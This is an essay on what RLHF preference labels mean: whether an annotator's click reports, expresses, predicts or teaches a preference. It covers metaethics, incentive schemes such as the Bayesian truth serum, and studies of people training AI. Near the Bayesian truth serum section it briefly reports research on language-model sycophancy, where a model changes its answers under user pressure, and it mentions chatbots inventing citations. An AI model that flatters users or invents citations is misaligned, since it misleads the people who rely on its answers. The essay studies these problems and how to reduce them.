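But "Which do you prefer?" also seems to be a question about the annotator. In the study of research reports, she answered it by choosing "Prefer Report 1", which needs only the word "I" to be a full sentence about herself. She may have been telling the researchers what she preferred, which would make her label a report of her preference after all.

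### Does a known convention turn an expression into a report?

Jackson and Pettit's main argument is that expressing an attitude through a convention amounts to reporting it. They start from John Locke's remark that people cannot agree to use a word for something unless they know what the thing is. Nobody could sensibly agree to use "Fred" for a shape she isn't allowed to see, for example. If English speakers use "good" to voice approval, they must be able to recognise approval in themselves, and they use the word sincerely only when they believe that they approve. Since that belief is true or false, Jackson and Pettit conclude that "That is good" would be true if the speaker approves and false if she doesn't, which makes it a report. The argument doesn't apply to a yawn, because people don't yawn by following a convention.

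An annotator's instructions explain what each button is for, so if she is sincere, she presses A because she believes that she prefers A. Her click would then be true if she does prefer A and false if she doesn't.

Cheers and boos look like counterexamples, since people boo deliberately and know what booing means. Jackson and Pettit grant that "Boo" is probably neither true nor false. They attribute this to the looseness of the convention, and compare "Boo" to "but", which suggests a contrast without making a sentence false when there is none. If they are right, the expression reading is in trouble, because annotation guidelines can be far more precise than the convention for booing. But looseness may be the wrong explanation. If a debating society required members to boo once for mild disapproval and twice for strong disapproval, the convention would be exact, but "That's false" would still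 be a strange reply to two boos.

The strangeness is unlikely to persuade Jackson and Pettit, because they think even orders can be true. On their account, "Shut the door" is true if the speaker did command that the door be shut. This kind of truth would be useless for judging labels, because if a click amounted to "I hereby choose A", every label would be true, including those of an annotator who always presses the left-hand button.

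A better reply compares attitudes with beliefs. Someone who sincerely says that snow is white normally believes that she believes it, but her sentence is about snow, not her mind. Likewise, a speaker can be aware of her own attitude without her words reporting it. Jackson and Pettit respond that "Snow is white" still reports the colour of snow, while expressivists have nothing comparable for "That is good" to report. The difference is real, but their conclusion doesn't follow from it, because what a person must believe to speak sincerely can differ from what she states. Suikkanen's *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism* lists Michael Smith, Daniel Stoljar, James Dreier and Michael Ridge among the philosophers who have answered the argument.

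The argument does show, however, that the report reading better handles the annotator who misjudges her own taste and marks the blunt reply. If sincerity requires having the preference, her label is insincere, which seems unfair because she isn't pretending. If it requires only believing that she has the preference, her label is sincere, and we would naturally describe her mistake as saying something false about herself.

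### Reasons and rubrics

Annotators also argue about quality as they argue about facts. One might reason that if it is bad to invent a statistic, it is bad to invent a quotation; it is bad to invent a statistic; so it is bad to invent a quotation. Logicians usually explain why such an argument is valid by saying that its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. Someone who thinks that "bad" only expresses an attitude needs another explanation. The Frege–Geach problem therefore returns for annotators who write reasons and apply rubrics, because they use sentences.

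Blackburn calls his answer quasi-realism. He starts with attitudes and tries to show that people who express them are still entitled to talk of truth, inference and knowledge. In an early version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the sentence with "if" expresses a commitment to disapprove of invented quotations if one disapproves of invented statistics. An annotator who accepts both premises but doesn't disapprove of an invented quotation has what Blackburn calls a "fractured sensibility". Her attitudes don't fit together, and a reviewer can point this out. Accepting a rubric can similarly commit her to favour any response with certain features over one without them.

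Talk of truth is easier to accommodate if, as some philosophers hold, "It is true that A is better" adds nothing to "A is better". On knowledge, Blackburn told Dall'Agnol that he would claim to know that one shouldn't be unkind to children. He firmly believes there should be a minimum wage, but wouldn't claim to know it, because an economist might change his mind. Claiming knowledge partly signals that one doesn't expect to revise a view. In that sense, an annotator could know that a reply mocking a bereaved user is worse, while being more open to revising her opinion of the birthday poems.

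Expressivists have found the word "not" harder to explain. Thinking that lying is not wrong differs both from failing to think it wrong and from thinking that it is wrong not to lie. Disapproval alone doesn't give expressivists enough states to distinguish the three. Labels raise a similar problem, because an annotator who says "A is not better than B" need not favour B, yet she has made a judgement that an undecided annotator has not. Gibbard holds that to think an option okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it, so "A is not better than B" might express a decision to rule out preferring A to B. Philosophers still debate whether expressivists can extend such accounts to all evaluative language.

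If quasi-realists can use attitudes to explain why people give reasons and accept corrections, then the fact that annotators do so no longer shows that their labels on tone or style report beliefs. It doesn't show that the labels express attitudes either, since annotators would behave this way on either view. Labels on doses are unaffected. Blackburn contrasts moral words with words such as "red" and "square", whose use depends on how things are in the world, and "500 mg" is like "red" and "square" in this respect.

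### Annotators who set their own view aside

Opera managers in nineteenth-century Paris paid a group called the claque to applaud. The applause was deliberate and everyone understood the convention, but it didn't show that the claque had enjoyed the singing. A paid annotator may be in a similar position. Coyne describes a role in which annotators answer as they think the designers would, and gives "Which best fits company policy?" as a question that evokes it. An annotator can answer that question well even if they think the policy is silly.

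A paid annotator's label can still express approval, just as a professional tea taster earns a wage and still relies on his own palate. But the label may not express the annotator's approval if the instructions replace the annotator's standard with someone else's.

An expressivist can reply that following a standard may itself involve an attitude. In his earlier work, Gibbard held that to call an action rational is, roughly, to express one's acceptance of a system of norms that permits it. Suppose an annotator accepts that correctness should outweigh charm. When she marks a dull but correct response as better, she expresses her acceptance of that norm, even if she enjoyed the other response more. This reply works for annotators who accept their guidelines, but not for one who would drop them when her shift ended. Her label is better understood as a description of how well the responses meet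 the guidelines.

The objection therefore shows that the expression reading doesn't fit many labels, particularly those that annotators give under a detailed rubric. The reading can still apply to labels from people whom the researchers asked for their own preference, such as the ChatGPT users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. It may also apply to some of the "slightly better" labels in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where the guidelines made room for personal preference. Within a single project, one annotator may be expressing approval while another gives the same label by applying a rule she doesn't care about.

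### "I prefer A" as an avowal

Bar-On's work offers a position between report and expression. She studies avowals, spontaneous statements about one's own present state of mind, such as "I'm scared of that snake". She separates the act of speaking from the sentence used. Someone who is glad to see a friend can express the same joy with a hug, by saying "It's so great to see you", or by saying "I'm so glad to see you". The hug states nothing, but the last sentence states that the speaker is glad, and is true if she is.

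"I prefer A" can work in the same way. An annotator who reads both reports, likes the first better and presses "Prefer Report 1" expresses her preference directly, and the words she chose also describe her correctly. Jackson and Pettit would accept at least this much, since they say that reporting an attitude is a good way to express it. On Bar-On's account, the truth of the sentence doesn't make the act any less expressive.

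Not every statement about oneself is an avowal. Bar-On mentions someone who says "I am feeling sad" only because a therapist has convinced him of it. An annotator could similarly look through her past labels, notice that she picked the shorter response nine times out of ten, and pick the shorter one again for that reason. She would be inferring her preference from evidence that anyone else could use. It would make sense to ask her how she knows that she prefers the shorter response, but the question would be odd if she had just read both and liked one better.

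For labels that answer "Which do you prefer?", treating the label as an avowal seems the most convincing account. It explains why such a label can be false, as when an annotator misjudges her own taste, and why annotators ordinarily need no evidence to give one. Bar-On's distinction also applies to "A is better". The sentence is about the response, but the act of saying it may voice approval. Bar-On leaves open what, if anything, would make an evaluative sentence true. A click on a response with no words attached is more like the hug, since it may express approval without stating anything.

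### What matters if the label is only evidence

A developer who only wants to know which response each annotator prefers does not need to settle whether a click can be true or false, because a sincere report, an avowal and a wordless expression all indicate the same preference.

Whether an annotator expresses a preference directly or reports it still makes some difference to the label's accuracy. A direct expression requires only that her click match her preference, while a report also requires her to be right about what she prefers. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a direct expression matches the preference 95% of the time and a report does so 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05², because two errors cancel out). Random errors of this size mostly shrink the score gaps that the reward model learns, without reversing them. Errors from a shared self-image are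 worse. If many annotators wrongly believe that they love candour, their reports will overstate how much they favour blunt replies, and collecting more labels won't correct this.

Whether the annotator had a preference at all matters much more than whether her label reports, expresses or predicts one. If she picks between two responses she likes equally, or applies a rubric she doesn't care about, her label looks like any other, but a developer who treats it as evidence of her approval will be wrong on all three accounts. Allowing ties would remove some of these labels, and separately asking annotators which response they would want for themselves would help identify others.

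## The label as a prediction of what others would say

When an annotator sets her own preference aside, her label may be a prediction of what other people would choose. Her own opinion then matters only as evidence of theirs.

### Users, communities and developers

Annotators often read prompts that strangers wrote, so the user is the obvious person whose preferences they might predict. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes asking annotators to do their best to infer what the user wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that an annotator who sees only the prompt may infer something the user didn't intend. They also stopped asking whether a response was "potentially harmful", because the question required too much speculation about how people would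 use the text.

Inferring what a user wants differs from predicting what he would choose. An annotator who judges that the blunt reply serves the café owner better is reporting a belief about the replies. To predict his choice, she would also have to consider whether he might enjoy the warm reply enough to pick it anyway.

Sometimes the annotator has to predict the views of a whole community, as in Coyne's example of asking whether most people would find a response offensive. Coyne says annotators can supply evidence about a community's views either by being good at detecting them or by belonging to a representative sample. Only the detectors have to make predictions, since members of a sample can give their own opinions, as in a poll, and let the developer generalize from them. A developer who wants detectors should therefore test how well annotators know the community, but screening a sample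 for the "right" opinions would make it unrepresentative.

Annotators may also answer as they think the developers would. Developers seldom ask for this outright, but they can encourage it through the way they hire and pay.

### Screening for agreement

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. They tested how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, with a soft cut-off of 75% for each task. They also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The contractors worked from the researchers' instructions and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues name themselves, along with the contractors and OpenAI's customers, as people they were aligning the model to.

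The researchers also decided which qualities took priority, telling annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while collecting training data, but reversing the order for the final evaluations. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions can't have been relying on the same personal preference each time.

The screening may have mattered less than it seems. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of annotators who took no screening test and produced no training data. These annotators agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% in the screened group, and they too strongly preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the older GPT-3. The screened annotators were evidently not following a taste peculiar to the researchers. But the second group presumably worked from similar instructions, and could have learned the researchers' priorities from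 them.

Developers still screen annotators for agreement. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, the team chose external annotators from 70 applicants, partly for their consistency with gold-standard evaluations. All annotators then rated and ranked 100 samples that had expert labels, and only those who agreed with these labels often enough moved on to live annotation. About 40% of the annotators were the project's own researchers and trained specialists, who presumably already had a good idea of what the project wanted.

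Other companies disclose less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect their data, found that Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 described testing annotators for alignment with the company's quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics. It is unclear whether the people who supplied preference labels took those tests, and Meta's later papers do not describe any.

Screening can produce agreement in two ways, and the annotators' test scores don't show which has happened. It may select people who already share the developers' taste, so their labels can express real preferences, or it may teach people which answers pass, so they can learn to predict the developers' judgments while keeping different tastes.

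### How pay can turn an opinion into a forecast

Return to the two birthday poems, and call the tender one A and the funny one B. Ben prefers B but expects 70% of the other annotators to choose A. The developer asks "Which poem do you prefer?" and pays him ten cents if his answer matches that of another annotator, drawn at random. His expected payments are:

- for answering A, 0.7 × 10 = 7 cents
- for answering B, 0.3 × 10 = 3 cents

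Ben does best by answering A, unless honesty is worth more than four cents to him or he has some other motive, such as wanting to influence what the model learns. Whatever his own taste, A pays better if he expects more than half of the others to choose it.

Paying annotators for agreeing with the majority makes it more tempting to predict what others would say. If nine other annotators judge the poems, and each independently has a 70% chance of choosing A, the majority will choose A about 90% of the time. At ten cents per match, Ben can expect to earn about nine cents for choosing A and one cent for choosing B. He is asked which poem he prefers, but he can expect to earn the most by choosing the one he thinks the majority will choose.

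The prospect of keeping the job can have the same effect. Suppose that annotators must match at least 75 of 100 gold labels, and that the developers wrote those labels according to their own taste. Ben shares their taste on 70% of such items, but he can tell what they would choose on 85%. If he answers according to his own taste, his chance of passing is about 16%. If he answers as he thinks they would, it is over 99%. (Both figures treat the items as independent.)

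Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls schemes that reward matching answers "disguised guessing games". He discusses an early computer game that rewarded two players for describing an image in the same way. A player who recognised an Iberian lynx would do better to write "lynx", because the other player was unlikely to know the species. Rewarding agreement can therefore filter out expert knowledge as well as unusual tastes.

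Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to such incentives. In a 2014 study that Lehmann reviews, Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple game in which each privately saw a signal and reported it. Workers whose payment depended on how their reports compared with other workers' reports soon began to coordinate on false reports that paid more. Workers who received a fixed payment were more truthful. The game made coordination unusually easy, because people played many rounds and could see what each outcome would pay. It also favored fixed pay, because telling the truth took no effort. An annotator on fixed pay might skim two long responses instead of reading them carefully.

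Rewards for predicting others do less harm when the others are likely to be right about a matter of fact. Lehmann also describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 forecasters. Some learned that they would earn the most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy. Those who learned this were nearly as accurate as people paid according to what happened, and they consulted as many sources. The best way to guess what an expert thinks about a drug dose is probably to look up the dose, so gold labels for doses can encourage honest work. Research helps Ben less, since his taste in poems differs from that of the people he has to match.

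### Asking for the opinion and the forecast separately

Paying for agreement tempts only people who suspect that they are in the minority, as Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, point out. Drazen Prelec had proposed a way to remove the temptation in 2004. His Bayesian truth serum asks each person for her own answer and, separately, for a forecast of how everyone's answers will divide. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

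information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The actual share is the proportion of people who gave the answer, and the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that proportion. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (Carvalho and Larson, 2011), 50% of people give an answer with a predicted share of 25%, and the answer scores ln 2, or 0.69. If the predicted share were 75%, it would score −0.41.

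A second part of the score penalises inaccurate forecasts. Suppose everyone in a group forecasts that 25% will choose A, but half choose A and half choose B. Those who chose A get an information score of 0.69 and those who chose B get −0.41, but everyone also loses 0.14 for the poor forecast. The totals are 0.55 and −0.55. In the standard version, the group's scores always add up to zero.

It is not obvious why this should make Ben honest, since he still expects most people to choose the tender poem. The reason is that he expects them to underestimate how many people share his taste. He thinks that 30% will choose the funny poem, but he supposes that the people who prefer the tender one will forecast only 20%. If those people make up 70% of the group and the rest forecast 30% as he does, the predicted share for the funny poem will be about 22.6%, and for the tender poem about 76.9%. Taking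 his expectations as exact, his information scores would be:

- for answering A, ln(70 / 76.9) = −0.09
- for answering B, ln(30 / 22.6) = 0.28

He now does best by giving his real preference.

The method depends on people treating their own opinions as evidence about other people's, and there is good evidence that they do. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Generalizing from oneself in this way can be reasonable, because a person who knows nothing else about the group at least has herself as a sample of one, though psychologists first regarded it as an egocentric mistake.

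The other assumptions, which Carvalho and Larson list for their own version of the method, are harder to accept. People must try to maximise their scores. They must start with the same beliefs about how opinions might divide, and revise them by Bayes' rule in light of their own opinion. Two people must make the same forecast if and only if they hold the same opinion, and the group must be so large that one answer barely changes the shares. Even then, the method makes honesty each person's best policy only if everyone else is honest. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, since people with the same opinion often make quite different forecasts.

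The method is hard to apply to preference labels because few people label each item. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one annotator, and each item in *HelpSteer3-Preference* had three to five. Lehmann describes later versions that work with two or three people, though they tend to be more complicated.

In their first experiment, Weaver and Prelec showed 133 people a list of names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. Participants who expected pay based on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than the control group did, but about as many of the real ones. This held even when they also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise. But the researchers had told these participants that honesty would raise their scores, without explaining the formula. Lehmann argues that most such studies test whether people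 believe this promise rather than whether the scoring works. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants who received no explanation also claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. Lehmann considers this evidence for the method itself, but thinks the overall evidence is still too weak to recommend using it. These experiments also tested whether people recognised names, which differs from whether they prefer a response.

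A recent application avoids one of the doubtful assumptions by using no human respondents. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) applied the score to groups of answers sampled from a single language model. They argue that such answers automatically share a starting point, unlike the answers of a group of annotators. Training on the score reduced the rate at which the model changed its answer under user pressure from 23% to 4%.

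For preference labels, the second question may be useful even without the payments. An annotator who chooses B while forecasting that 70% of the others will choose A isn't using her label to predict the majority's choice. An annotator who always chooses the response she expects to be popular is harder to classify. She may be predicting, have common tastes, or assume that everyone is like her.

### How well people predict each other

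Even an annotator who tries to predict a user's preference may do it badly. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) collected 314 conversations between crowdworkers and chatbots, each about 20 utterances long. The crowdworkers rated their own conversations on five-point scales, including one for preference. For 96 of the conversations, three other people read the text and rated it "as if they were the users". The researchers compared the average of these three ratings with the user's own.

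The correlation between users' and readers' preference ratings was only 0.14 for 50 conversations about emotional experiences, and 0.35 for 46 conversations about factual topics. (A correlation of 1 would mean that users and readers put the conversations in the same order, and 0 would mean that their orders were unrelated.) In one conversation, a user who was excited about moving out west gave the lowest possible rating, 1, while the three readers' ratings averaged 3.67.

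Of the studies considered here, this one is closest to preference labeling, but people rated whole conversations instead of choosing between two responses. The samples are also small. With 50 conversations, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value from slightly below zero to about 0.4. The readers gave no separate ratings from their own point of view, so Numaya and colleagues could not test whether imagining oneself as the user works better than saying what one likes.

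Evidence about emotions supports the same conclusion. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 American social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions in each, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". For each post, six other people then tried to identify the emotions the author had expressed. Three of them shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author in at least two of these.

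Li and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if annotators find most of the emotions that authors reported and add few that they did not. The similar annotators scored 0.32 and the dissimilar ones 0.28, so a shared background helped only a little. Averaged across the emotions, the similar annotators identified only 29% of the cases that authors had reported. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 did better, at 0.40. Annotators could well predict preferences more accurately than emotions, because choosing between two responses is easier than selecting from a list of 28 similar options.

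Raters can also struggle to predict what people with different politics would say. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) analysed judgments of 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. American raters had said whether each comment offended them and whether it would offend people with other political leanings, which is called vicarious annotation. Independents predicted what offended Republicans more accurately than Democrats did, and what offended Democrats more accurately than Republicans did. Even so, the chance-corrected agreement between the Independents' majority prediction for Republicans and the Republicans' own majority verdict was only 0.354.

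Republicans also agreed with one another more when predicting other groups' reactions than when giving their own. The raters may have shared an oversimplified picture of their opponents. High inter-annotator agreement is therefore weak evidence that predictions are right, as it was for beliefs. The raters were judging offence, though, and a comment on cable news is likely to divide people by party more than a reply about a spreadsheet.

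Predicting what most people in a group would choose is easier than predicting what one member would choose. If 60% of similar users would choose the warm reply to the café plan, an annotator who knows this and always predicts the warm reply will be right about individual users only 60% of the time, and nobody with the same information could do better. The low figures for individual users and authors may therefore understate how well annotators can predict what most users want. But if a hundred labels each correctly predict the majority's choice, all hundred will favor the warm reply. They won't reflect the 40% of users who would not choose it, which affects what a reward model learns.

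### Whether every label could be a prediction

If all annotators predict what the others will say, and none consults her own opinion, it is unclear what any of them is predicting. The economist John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper competition of this kind in 1936. Readers had to pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader who came closest to the average choice. A shrewd competitor ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects the others to pick, but the others are doing the same, so any face could win if everyone expected it to.

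Predictions of preference therefore depend on somebody having a preference, but that person may never label anything. Every annotator in a project could coherently try to predict users' reactions to a chatbot's replies, in which case none of the labels would express a preference. Annotators can also predict users indirectly. The InstructGPT annotators had to agree with the researchers to be hired, and the researchers wanted a model that followed users' intentions. An annotator who predicted the researchers was therefore relying on the researchers' guess about users.

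The objection is stronger if annotators are predicting one another, as they are when a developer pays them for matching the majority. The regress still stops if some annotators say what they really prefer, because the others then have real preferences to predict.

But a mixed pool doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Suppose every annotator prefers short responses, but nine in ten believe that most people like long ones and label accordingly. Then 90% of the labels will favour long responses. An annotator who looks at past labels to see what people like will find her belief confirmed, though nobody has the preference she is predicting. If the developer drops annotators who often disagree with the majority, the first to be dropped will be the tenth who honestly reported their own preference.

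The developer could discover the mistake by asking some people for their own preference, in a setting where they gain nothing by matching anyone else's answer, and keeping those answers separate. Pandita and colleagues could judge the vicarious ratings only because members of each political group had also said what offended them personally. They suggest that if one group predicts another well, researchers can recruit fewer people from the second group, though researchers would still need some of its members to check the predictions.

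## Labels given to teach the system

Annotators usually know that a developer will train a system on their labels, so they can choose a label for its effect on that system. Suppose an annotator thinks the warm reply to the café plan is better because the blunt one is needlessly harsh. But she has read fifty replies that day in which the assistant praised a bad idea, so she marks the blunt reply as better, hoping the assistant will learn to flatter people less.

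Her label would be false as a report and insincere as an expression. It isn't a prediction either, since she isn't guessing what anyone else would choose. If the label is meant to teach the assistant, it is a bad label only if training on it leaves the assistant as flattering as before or teaches it something else she didn't want.

### Treats, commands and shopping lists

A dog trainer who wants a dog to sit may give it a treat for lowering its haunches halfway. She rewards the half-sit because it brings the dog closer to sitting. She isn't using the treat to say that half-sitting is good, and she may not like it.

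A label given for this kind of reason resembles a command. On the usual view, which Jackson and Pettit reject, "Shut the door" is neither true nor false, and its point is to get the door shut. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include "butter" but the man bought margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper's mistake is in what he bought. A label that reports which response is better is like the detective's list, and a label given to teach is like the shopper's. If the assistant goes on flattering people after training, an annotator who gave her label to teach has no reason to take it back.

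Training adjusts a reward model's scores to fit the label, but the model does not recognise the label as a request, as a person would recognise a command. People who teach with rewards may not allow for this. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) used a virtual animal-training task to test whether teachers expect a learner to collect as much reward as it can or to take each reward as a comment on what it has just done. In both experiments, people's feedback fitted the second expectation better. The group stated the same conclusion in the title of a later paper, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

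The two kinds of learner can draw different lessons from the same feedback. If a trainer praises a dog whenever it returns to the path, a dog that only wants praise may learn to leave the path so that it can come back. Likewise, an annotator who marks the blunt reply as better to discourage flattery relies on the system to identify which feature she had in mind. If the blunt reply is also shorter, the reward model may learn to favour short replies.

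### People who knew they were training an AI

The main evidence that people change their choices when they are training a system comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments in which people responded to such proposals. Only some participants learned that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Those who thought they were training the AI changed their behaviour to make the AI fairer, whether or not they stood to benefit.

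Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) reported two earlier experiments of this kind in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. Each participant responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The participant's share ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of the training on every round. The other 103 people heard nothing about training.

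The people who knew about the training rejected more unfair offers than the others did, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations (estimated from the test statistics), and treated fair offers much the same. A second experiment added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected more unfair offers than the uninformed group (by about 0.7 standard deviations), as did the group who expected to face the AI themselves (about 0.6), so self-interest alone can't explain the change. The difference between these two informed groups was not significant.

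Rejecting an offer cost participants very little money. Each received a bonus of 5% of what she had earned on one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 meant losing 15 cents if that round was chosen. If every amount appeared equally often, a person who rejected all the unfair offers gave up about five cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to teach if it cost them more. This concern matters less for preference labels, because an annotator normally earns the same whichever response she marks, unless the developer pays for agreement.

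In the 2024 study, participants could return for another session, in which they learned that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier continued to behave differently, and Treiman and colleagues concluded that the behaviour had become a habit. Participants may also have wanted to be consistent, or have come to think that such offers deserved rejection. Whichever explanation is right, an annotator who has spent a month marking down flattery to teach a system could keep doing so after the labels are no longer used for training.

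It is less clear that participants were teaching. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers hadn't asked about motives, and Kool said the experiment might simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. In the 2023 experiments, the webcam icon could also have made people feel watched.

In the three experiments of a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI would instead learn to respond to proposals that people made in a later session. A participant who expected to make those proposals could profit twice by accepting low offers, because she would get money now and face an AI that accepted low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train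 AI. The rejections do show that participants weren't simply maximising their earnings, but a participant could also have thought carefully and decided to teach the AI to refuse a bad deal.

Concern for the people an AI will later affect doesn't always change behaviour. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, had participants make 30 choices about how to divide money with a partner who had no say. An algorithm learned from these choices and made one more division itself. Learning that their choices would also supply training data for a future pair did not make participants more generous. They became fairer only when their own later earnings depended on the future pair's and they might have to swap places with their partner. But everyone in the study, including the comparison group, knew that their choices would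 train an algorithm, so the study doesn't contradict the finding that this knowledge changes people's choices. It does cast some doubt on altruism as the explanation.

People may also know about the training but pay it no attention. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let some participants choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read about how the AI would use their data. Most agreed to contribute, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, participants spent a similar amount of time reading detailed and brief disclosures, and showed similar changes in behaviour.

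Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosure alters training data only when people engage with it. However, participants chose whether to read the disclosure, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness. The 2023 experiments put the notice in the instructions and repeated it on every round, which may be why informing people seemed to be enough. Annotators probably fall between these two cases, since they know what their labels are for but may not think about it while comparing two recipes.

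None of these experiments used responses from a language model. A player who refuses $2 loses money and punishes the proposer, but an annotator who marks a response usually does neither. The results make it plausible that some annotators teach the system, but they don't show how many do.

### What the annotator thinks the system can do

An annotator who labels to teach a system should take its abilities into account. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. If the car will always drive perfectly, the annotator should prefer the short road. If it will sometimes swerve, she should prefer the long one, even if the clip she is judging shows the car driving flawlessly beside the cliff. In the paper's model, her label depends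 on how well she expects the car to drive after training.

To test whether such beliefs affect labels, Dandekar and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Every video showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Before comparing the videos, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. The researchers recruited 259 people, excluded those who failed quality checks, and analysed data from 46 people in each group.

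People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash is more likely to have given the more cautious answers, by 31 percentage points. People who saw no introductory video didn't differ significantly from either group. The analysis included only answers about which participants were extremely confident, so it may not describe ordinary labels well.

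The researchers also asked what the car still needed to learn, and the answers suggested that people who had seen the crash thought less of its driving. But the crash may have made them more nervous about driving in general. Showing another group a crash by a different car would help separate the two explanations. The study also can't show whether people label differently when they mean to teach, because the instructions told everyone that the labels were a way to improve the car.

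An annotator could reason about a chatbot in a similar way. Suppose one response correctly cites a court case from memory, and the other tells the user to look the case up. The first is more helpful, but if the annotator thinks the chatbot usually invents its citations, she may choose the second to discourage it from citing cases. The driving study makes this more believable, but it tested preferences about how a car drives, and there is often less that can go wrong after a single chatbot response.

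Dandekar and colleagues also worked out how much a mistaken belief can cost. They compare the trained agent with the best one that any labelling of the same pairs could have produced. If the annotator misjudges the value of one action in one situation by an amount δ, the agent's expected total reward falls short of that standard by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward for each step that it lies in the future. The loss is at most ten times the mistake if γ is 0.9, and a hundred times if γ is 0.99, because in the worst case the agent repeats the bad action at every step. If she makes several mistakes, the largest one sets the limit.

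This is a limit on the damage, so it doesn't show that mistaken beliefs usually do much harm. The proof also assumes noiseless labels and an agent that stores a separate choice for each situation. The bound therefore doesn't cover language models, in which a label on one prompt can change the response to another.

In a simulation with artificial labels, accurate beliefs about the agent's control usually helped, but not always. When the agent moved at random half of the time, it averaged −7.36 with labels that allowed for this, compared with −8.45 with labels that assumed perfect control. When it moved at random a tenth of the time, it did better with labels that assumed perfect control (3.11 compared with 1.47).

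### Exaggerating to outweigh other annotators

An annotator may also adjust what she teaches to what she thinks other annotators are teaching. Suppose a developer asks three people how long a typical answer should be and trains the model to match the average. Ana wants 200 words, and the others want 250 and 300. If she answers honestly, the target will be 250 words. If she says 50, it will be 200, which is what she wants. In ordinary labelling, she could exaggerate by choosing the shorter response even when she finds it too short.

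Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that some existing methods for combining different people's preferences reward this kind of exaggeration. In the worst case, one strategic annotator can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. But any method that always makes honesty each annotator's best policy can also produce a poor model. With k annotators, it can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the average benefit that the best model would provide.

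Using the median would remove Ana's incentive, because the middle answer is 250 whether she says 200 or 50. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a more elaborate method based on medians, which leaves only a limited incentive to exaggerate under further assumptions. Their results concern what annotators could gain, and a paid annotator who supplies one label in ten thousand has little to gain from answering strategically. But the people in the ultimatum game seemed willing to train an AI they would never meet, so an annotator might exaggerate without expecting to benefit.

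### The attitude behind a lesson

The annotator who marks the blunt reply does have a relevant attitude, since she wants an assistant that flatters people less. A teaching label can therefore express a preference about how the system should behave in general. For example, Ana might like the funny poem more but mark the tender one because she doesn't want chatbots to joke about people's ages.

When an annotator chooses a label to teach the system, her preference about its behavior is harder to infer, because the label also depends on how she thinks the system behaves and learns. Two annotators who both want medium-length answers may give conflicting labels if one thinks the model rambles and marks the short response, while the other thinks it is too curt and marks the long one. An annotator who teaches the model to follow a policy she finds silly may not even want the result, just as a professional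 dog trainer may teach a trick that only the owner likes.

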